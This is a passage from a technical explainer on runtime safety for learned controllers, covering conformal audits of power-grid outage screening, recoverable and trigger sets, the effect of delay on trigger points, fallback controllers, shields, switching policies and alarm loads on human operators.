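Even with no violations, the audit needs at least 15 outages below the threshold to support the 15% limit with 90% confidence, 22 for a 10% limit and 45 for a 5% limit. Manoharan tried eight audit sizes and picked the cheapest after looking at the results, so each size had to pass a stricter test, which raised the minimum for the 15% limit to 27 outages.

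### What the audit achieved

Manoharan tested the method on three public grid models, which have 118, 300 and 1,354 buses (connection points). When load was scaled up, thresholds calibrated on past data failed on the 118-bus grid and on the largest, PEGASE. Between 50% and 86% of the outages skipped on those two grids would have caused overloads, compared with the permitted 15%.

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which moves the threshold after each observed error, did better but stayed near 50% on PEGASE. Under heavy load, every outage in one group caused overloads, but 97% of them had scores that predicted none. The most dangerous outages therefore looked as safe as any, so skipping any checks based on the score meant skipping some of these outages. ACI can still reduce its errors per step by sometimes checking everything, but that doesn't make the remaining skips any safer.

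The audited method stayed within the limit on all three grids:

| Grid | All outages that cause overloads | Skipped outages that cause overloads | Share of outages fully checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118-bus | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 300-bus | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| PEGASE | 34% | 0.3% | 23% or 47% |

For PEGASE, the study gives the share of cases checked as 23% in one table and 47% in two others, for the same limit and a single operating point. The higher figure fits its headline claim of savings between 29% and 75%, because checking 23% would save 77%, which is outside that range.

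The result for the 300-bus grid is less impressive than it looks, because only 4% of the grid's outages caused overloads and an operator who skipped every outage would have met the 15% limit on average. The limit applies to the share of skipped outages that are dangerous, not the share of dangerous outages that the method misses. It is also much looser than the N-1 rule, which allows no line whose loss would overload another. If an operator skips 200 outages, a 15% limit permits 30 such lines.

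Stricter limits require checking more outages. At a 5% limit, the method checked 37% of outages on the 300-bus grid and 53% on PEGASE, but it had to check every outage on the 118-bus grid, which has too few outages for a large enough audit. At 1%, it could skip outages only on PEGASE, where it checked 76%. An operator can also list the lines whose loss would do the most damage so that they always get a full check.

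Manoharan compared several screening methods on PEGASE. When every outage that the linear approximation predicted to be safe was skipped, 33.5% of the skipped outages were dangerous, about the same as the share among all outages. Adding a 10% safety buffer made no difference. Fully checking the highest-scoring 47% of outages reduced the share to 6.8%, and auditing reduced it to 1.1% with the same number of checks. Without an audit, an operator could not have known that checking 47% would be enough. Manoharan labels this a test of controller-induced shift in the table, but later attributes the shift in all the earlier experiments to load scaling.

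The one clear test of controller-induced shift used a heavily loaded version of the 300-bus grid. Past data came from an operator who shared the load proportionally among generators. The new controller minimised generation cost and ignored the N-1 rule, which raised the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%. With a fixed threshold from the old data, the method checked 54% of all outages, and 16.6% of those it skipped were dangerous. Auditing reduced that share to 4.3% but required checking 84% of all outages.

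The fixed threshold was therefore only slightly over the limit here, and the audit saved 16% of the work. Checking all of the roughly 268 outages on a lightly loaded version of this grid takes about three seconds, at 12 milliseconds each. Saving about half a second probably matters little to an operator, so auditing makes more sense on larger grids or when there are many operating points to check.

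Manoharan also counted how often the share of dangerous outages exceeded 15% in a test, which was permitted in up to 10% of tests. When each test combined about 1,000 outages from several operating points, this happened in 5.8% of tests on the 118-bus grid and never on the other two. With a single operating point per test, it never happened on any grid. The tests repeatedly drew from the same simulated data, so they confirm the statistics but provide little evidence about other grids.

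The 90% confidence applies to each operating point separately. A controller that proposes a new one every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and the guarantee would allow about 29 of them to go over the limit. To be 90% confident that none will go over during the day, the operator can divide the 10% by 288. An audit of fixed size then needs 50 clean cases instead of 15.

All the grids in the study were simulated, with line ratings that Manoharan chose, and the controller in the last test was an optimiser rather than a learned one. The guarantee covers overheated lines but not voltage limits. It also excludes outages for which the full calculation finds no solution, on the assumption that they cut off part of the grid. But a missing solution can also indicate voltage collapse. Counting these cases as violations on the 300-bus grid did not push the result over the limit.

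The method also assumes the full calculation is correct. If a line's real capacity is lower than the one in the model, every audit could pass while the line overheats.

### Where cheap and harmless checks exist

Auditing is useful when an operator can check some cases but not all of them, and when a check doesn't disturb the system. N-1 screening meets both conditions because the check calculates whether the grid would survive losing a line, without disconnecting the line.

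The battery network's operator could use the same approach before accepting a setting from the learned controller. Suppose the next hour could bring any of 1,000 combinations of load and cloud cover. A fast voltage forecast can score them all, and a full power flow calculation can check a random 100 and all those with high scores. This would catch a forecast that had become inaccurate under new conditions, but not corroded connectors, because the calculation would use the old impedance too. Detecting corrosion requires real measurements, and for a five-minute voltage forecast the meter already checks every case.

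Physical inspections are slower but often harmless. If a learned model decides which transformers don't need a visit, the utility could send a crew to a random sample of them. Finding no fault in 45 would give 90% confidence that at most 5% of the transformers the model had ruled out were faulty, provided the crew recognises the fault. Because each visit is expensive, the utility might wait for a martingale alarm before ordering a new sample. If the audit is a calculation that takes milliseconds, it can run at every decision, and the alarm is unnecessary.

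Finding out whether the learned controller would have failed on a flagged day requires letting it keep running, which risks a real failure.

The permitted error rate affects how long an audit takes as much as the type of check does. To show with 90% confidence that at most one case in 1,000 is bad, an operator needs 2,302 checks with no bad results. At 12 milliseconds each, the checks take 28 seconds. A crew that inspects five transformers a day would need 461 working days, and the network could change again before the crew finished.

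## Connecting the flag to a fallback controller or a human operator

A flag prevents a failure only if whatever takes over can still prevent it. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator by saving a robot's state every few steps, restarting several times from each saved state, and counting how often the task succeeded. One vision-language-action model failed in 66 runs. In 14 of them, the model had at least an even chance of succeeding from at least one saved state if it carried on unaided. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go of what it is holding and backs away before the model resumes.

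In the other 32 runs, neither response had an even chance of working at any saved state, so an earlier alarm would not have helped. That number may be somewhat too high because the estimates were deliberately cautious. The time available to act can also be short. In one failed run, recovery was still feasible at step 48 but no longer feasible at step 56, the next saved state.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

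Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, defines three sets of states for learned controllers in mobile-phone networks:

- The safe set contains every state within the operating limits.
- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can bring the system back to normal without leaving the safe set on the way.
- The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor stays quiet. The flag goes up when the system leaves it.

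The trigger set has to lie inside the recoverable set, which lies inside the safe set. Al-Eryani describes confusing the safe set with the recoverable set as a common error. A state can meet every limit and still be one from which the fallback can't prevent failure.

Suppose the battery network's voltage is 0.97 per unit at 6 p.m., above the lower limit of 0.95, but the batteries are empty and the evening load will soon pull the voltage below the limit. This state is safe but not recoverable, because the optimiser can use only the same empty batteries and the capacitor banks. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more control over the system than the learned controller, since otherwise it cannot undo what that controller did. Allowing the optimiser to reduce some customers' load would give it this extra control and enlarge the recoverable set.

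Engineers have long used the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified safety controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one of its switching rules. At each control interval, a decision module checks whether the system would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. The complex controller runs for that interval only if the check passes, so a system that starts in the recoverable set stays there.

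This check needs a reliable model of the system under the fallback. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) also requires such a model for its recovery mode, and its guarantee holds only while a certified switch to that mode remains possible. A conformal flag is useful when nobody can calculate the recoverable set accurately, but it provides an error rate instead of certainty.

### How delay shrinks the trigger set

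The system keeps moving between the moment it leaves the trigger set and the moment the fallback takes effect. If it approaches the edge r of the recoverable set at a speed of at most v, and the total delay is d, the flag has to go up no later than

r − v·d.

Suppose the voltage can rise by 0.001 a minute, and the optimiser can keep it below 1.05 if it takes effect while the voltage is at most 1.046. The latest meter reading may be five minutes old, the optimiser needs one minute to calculate its settings, and the batteries need four minutes to reach them. The voltage could rise by 0.010 in those ten minutes, so the flag has to trigger at a reading of 1.036.

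| Arrangement | Total delay | Flag must go up at |
|---|---|---|
| Readings every 5 minutes, automatic takeover | 10 minutes | 1.036 |
| Readings every 15 minutes, automatic takeover | 20 minutes | 1.026 |
| Readings every 5 minutes, and a person needs 15 minutes to respond | 25 minutes | 1.021 |

If the voltage reaches 1.03 on most good days, only the first arrangement is practical. Delay is even more harmful when a deviation compounds. If the deviation grows by 10% at each step, a ten-step delay means the flag has to go up at 39% of the largest recoverable deviation.

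The delay includes everything from taking a measurement to the response taking effect. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), software agents adjust a mobile network every five seconds. Sampling takes about one more second, and the new settings take about a quarter of a second to reach the network. The paper puts the total at about seven seconds, most of which is the wait for the agents' next decision. The safety check also takes time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that the check gets only a fraction of the control cycle, because deciding on an action, communicating it and carrying it out must fit in the same cycle.

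Infrequent measurements can miss short problems. In *Data-Driven Adaptive Resource Allocation for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026), a device switches between mobile connections when signal measurements deteriorate. These measurements arrive once a second, so switching mainly helps with lasting degradation rather than dips shorter than a second. The device can also switch based on packet delays, but it can measure a packet's delay only after receiving the packet, so it detects longer delays later. A meter on the battery network would have a similar weakness if the fault that disturbed the voltage also slowed the meter's communications.

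In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) automatically generate proofs for two of these timing questions: whether the decision module samples often enough and whether the system recovers within a set time.

To recover some of the operating range lost to delay, the engineer can forecast the voltage ten minutes ahead and add a calibrated error margin, instead of assuming that the voltage always rises at its maximum speed. With a margin of 0.005, the flag goes up when the forecast reaches 1.041. On most days the voltage rises slowly, so this causes fewer false alarms than a fixed trigger at 1.036, but the protection now depends on the forecast's accuracy.

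The earlier procedure for calibrating on recorded failures took each day's highest score up to half an hour before the voltage left its band. If tests of the real equipment show that a takeover needs 45 minutes, the engineer can reuse the same failures but must cut off their scores 15 minutes earlier. Each day's highest score can then only stay the same or fall, so the threshold may have to drop too, which would cause more false alarms.

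### The risk that remains

Suppose the learned controller fails in one run out of 1,000, the flag misses 5% of those failures, and the fallback fails to prevent 10% of the failures that are flagged in time. With π as the controller's failure rate, m as the miss rate and q as the fallback's failure rate, the share of runs that end badly is

π[m + (1 − m)q] = 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.000145,

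or 1.45 runs in 10,000. Misses account for 0.5 of these and the fallback for 0.95, almost twice as much. The table gives the same calculation per 100,000 runs.

| | Missed failures | Flagged but not prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| Miss rate halved to 2.5% | 2.5 | 9.75 | 12.25 |
| Fallback's failure rate halved to 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 |
| Flag never misses | 0 | 10 | 10 |

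Halving the fallback's failure rate helps slightly more than eliminating the flag's misses. An engineer who has spent months collecting failures to calibrate the flag may therefore gain more from testing the fallback. To show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails at most 10% of the time, the engineer needs 29 independent flagged cases in which the learned controller would have failed, and the fallback must prevent failure in all of them. These tests have to start from states that raise the flag, because a fallback that works well on ordinary days may not work with half-empty batteries in a heatwave.

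The calculation also assumes that the fallback never turns a good run into a bad one. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the fallback takes over in about 500 good runs out of 10,000. If it caused a failure in 1% of those, it would add five bad runs, more than three times the 1.45 above. At about 1.7%, the network would do no better than with the learned controller alone.

False alarms can outweigh the benefit of stopping early, even when the fallback is harmless. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the overhead of stopping a flagged robot and restarting its task. Even with a detector that caught every failure immediately, unnecessary restarts would outweigh the benefit of stopping early once the false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, added overhead equivalent to 0.0835 restarts per completed task, compared with never intervening. The real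 monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard accuracy and timing measures, but in none of the 15 comparisons of overhead against never intervening.

All the failures in those tests were timeouts, so stopping early saved only time. Preventing a failure on a power network can be far more valuable. With the figures above and a harmless fallback, the flag prevents 8.55 failures in 10,000 runs and causes about 500 false alarms. The flag is worth having if one voltage failure is worse than about 58 unnecessary takeovers by the optimiser.

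### Keeping a fallback plan available

Fallback-safe model predictive control, a method from 2023, keeps a robot from entering a state that is safe but not recoverable. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first part, and then plans again. In this version, the main plan relies on a learned perception system, but the controller must always have a safe fallback plan that doesn't use perception. A conformally calibrated monitor raises a flag when perception errors exceed what the controller can tolerate, and the robot then follows the fallback plan.

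The calibration limits the chance of a missed perception fault, while the planning constraint ensures the fallback is still usable when the flag is raised. On the battery network, the corresponding constraint would require the learned controller to keep enough charge for the optimiser to get through the evening peak. The controller would therefore use the batteries less, even on days when nothing went wrong.

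*SCRAMPPI* (2026) applies a similar constraint to each command. Before the system carries out a command, the planner checks that the system could still recover from the next state. If it couldn't, the planner tries the first command of the best plan it has already accepted. Once a recovery begins, its countdown doesn't restart at each control update, so the system can't postpone its return to safety indefinitely.

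### Shielding with a latent world model

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a shield for a robot arm that pours from an opaque bottle. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, which the robot must not spill. The shield uses a latent world model, a neural network that compresses observations into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change with the robot's actions. The shield simulates the next 16 steps of the planned movement and calculates the highest probability of a spill. If this reaches a threshold, a fallback plan replaces the movement.

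One model learned from camera images alone, and another learned from camera images and readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger. The camera shows a spill only after it has started, whereas the touch sensor can help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave spill probabilities below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. The model with touch gave a probability that low before a spill only once in 50 trials.

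The thresholds are based on 50 recorded spills and a target miss rate of 12%. Under the rule for recorded failures, each threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 scores, which gives an average miss rate of 6/51, or 11.8%. The thresholds were 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Each shield then had 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
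|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: robot spilled the rice | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: shield stopped the movement unnecessarily | 82% | 40% |

The miss rate was close to its target for both models, and with 50 trials the difference could easily be chance. The touch sensor more than halved the false alarms. The trials ended as soon as the shield intervened, so they tested the flag but not the fallback.

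A second task tested the fallback. The robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. Here, the safety filter learned both when to intervene and what to do, and its threshold was fixed rather than set by conformal prediction. With a world model trained only on ordinary camera images, the fallback left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. With a model also trained to reconstruct infrared images, but given only ordinary images in operation, the fallback lifted the pan in all 20, though at less consistent temperatures.

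Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how. A fallback that relies on the same model as the flag can also fail in the cases the flag misses. The battery network's optimiser does not use the five neural networks, but if its cable data are as old as theirs, corrosion can cause errors in both.

### Giving an adapting controller time to recover

Some learned controllers can recover on their own from a fault that at first looks like a failure. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a controller that identifies which of a spacecraft's actuators is faulty and adapts to it. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none. A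 shield checks the whole system against nine formal rules.

A latching shield, which keeps control once it takes over, can cut off a recovery that was about to succeed. Shojaei therefore uses split conformal prediction to set a recovery deadline and considers the controller's adaptation when deciding whether to engage the shield. This kept the controller 94.5% autonomous while the shield still caught failures to recover.

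An engineer can set a deadline of this kind from past recovery times. Suppose the fallback should interrupt at most 5% of the recoveries that would have succeeded. With 99 past successful recoveries, the deadline is the 95th-shortest time, and the 5% limit holds if the recoveries are exchangeable. On the battery network, the controller might need an hour to adjust after a switch changes the topology, and a calibrated deadline would keep the optimiser from taking over after ten minutes.

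The deadline doesn't make it safe to wait, because it comes from runs that recovered and provides no information about how quickly other runs become unrecoverable. Regardless of the deadline, the fallback has to take over as soon as the system is about to leave the recoverable set. Waiting is also less worthwhile when the fault is unfamiliar, since a retrained version of the spacecraft controller succeeded only 57% to 67% of the time on faults beyond the training range.

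### Latching, returning control and repeated switching

The simplest policy after a takeover is never to return control. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the system stores a recovery sequence at every step. If the main controller proves faulty, the system follows the stored sequence back to a region that the backup can handle, and the backup stays in charge permanently. This policy is easy to analyse, but a single false alarm ends the use of the learned controller.

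Other systems return control only when certain conditions are met. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system, normal driving resumes after a recovery manoeuvre only if a new path passes the admission check. Otherwise the system plans another recovery, and if it finds no acceptable path, it brakes. The braking does not have to pass the check, so it carries less assurance than a verified manoeuvre. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) limits how long a learned controller can run without reaching its goal. If V measures the remaining distance and ν is the progress the monitor requires per step, the controller reaches its goal or hands over within about 1 + V/ν steps. With V = 20 and ν = 0.5, the limit is about 41 steps.

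If the learned controller regains control as soon as the score falls below the threshold, control may switch back and forth every few minutes. Using two thresholds can reduce this switching. For example, the optimiser could take over when the spread among the five networks exceeds 0.5 and return control only after the spread has stayed below 0.3 for an hour.

A minimum dwell time, during which no further switch is allowed, also prevents rapid switching. It should be longer than the delay in the control loop, since otherwise the system may switch again before the last switch has had any visible effect. *Taming the Agentic RAN* sets it at eight seconds for a delay of about seven, and its test software will not start if the dwell time is shorter than the delay. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a minimum dwell time for switches between operating modes, including switches from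 a learning-based controller to a fallback.

Engineers can instead filter the measurements before they reach the flag. *TriSLA* (2026), a system that manages 5G networks, combines measurements over a window so that short bursts of traffic don't cause repeated changes. Detection took about 2.1 seconds in its tests. Filtering lengthens the delay before a takeover, which shrinks the trigger set. A dwell time that holds the fallback in place has neither effect because it starts after the takeover.

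Meta (2026) describes a controller for its privacy infrastructure that moves from normal operation to conserving resources and then to pausing, and reverses these steps when conditions improve. But if a systemic fault repeats, the controller stops and hands the problem to a person.

For the battery network, latching until midnight is a sensible default. It has little downside at about 19 flags a year, and it fits the calibration, which covers only one takeover per day. Before the learned controller resumes in the morning, the operator should bring the batteries back to a charge that was common at the start of the calibration days.

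### When the fallback is a person

Guidance for industrial control rooms gives a rough limit on how many alarms one operator can handle. Under both the EEMUA 191 guide, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and the ISA-18.2 standard, from the International Society of Automation, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, is acceptable. ISA-18.2 gives about twice that rate as the most an operator can manage.

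One network with a 5% daily false-alarm rate adds about one alarm every 20 days, so it would take 3,000 such networks to reach the operator's limit of 150 alarms a day. But if the 5% applied to each five-minute check, one network would produce about 14 false alarms a day, and just over ten networks would reach the limit. That limit covers all the alarms an operator receives, so the flags can use only part of it.

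Average alarm rates also hide the worst hours. ISA-18.2 describes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. If a heatwave raised the flag on 100 networks within half an hour, the operator would get about 33 alarms every ten minutes. Grouping them into a single alarm that lists the affected networks would make the screen easier to read, but one person still couldn't take control of all 100. Even at a low alarm rate, an operator may stop responding promptly if fewer than one flag in fifty is right, as calculated earlier.

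After an alarm, a human operator needs time to notice it, work out the cause, choose a response and have that response take effect. In the voltage example, a flag at 1.030 leaves 16 minutes before the voltage could reach 1.046. Measurement, calculation and the batteries' response take ten of those minutes, so the operator has six. An on-call engineer who has to wake up and log in would probably be too late.

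A utility can measure response times in unannounced drills and calibrate them like any other score. After 19 drills, the next response has at most a 5% chance of taking longer than the longest one so far, if it is exchangeable with them. Responses in drills held on quiet weekday mornings would not be exchangeable with the response to an alarm at 3 a.m. during a storm. Accuracy tests can't replace such drills. For example, the flight-test alarm described earlier shows the pilot a p-value, but counting its misses and false alarms in simulated flights doesn't measure how quickly a pilot would react.

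If there is an automatic fallback, the operator does not have to act within those six minutes. The optimiser can take over at once, and the operator can then find out what happened and decide when the learned controller should resume. A person has to take over immediately only when the optimiser can't find settings that keep the voltage within its limits. That case needs its own alarm, which should go off early enough for the operator to reduce load or call for help.
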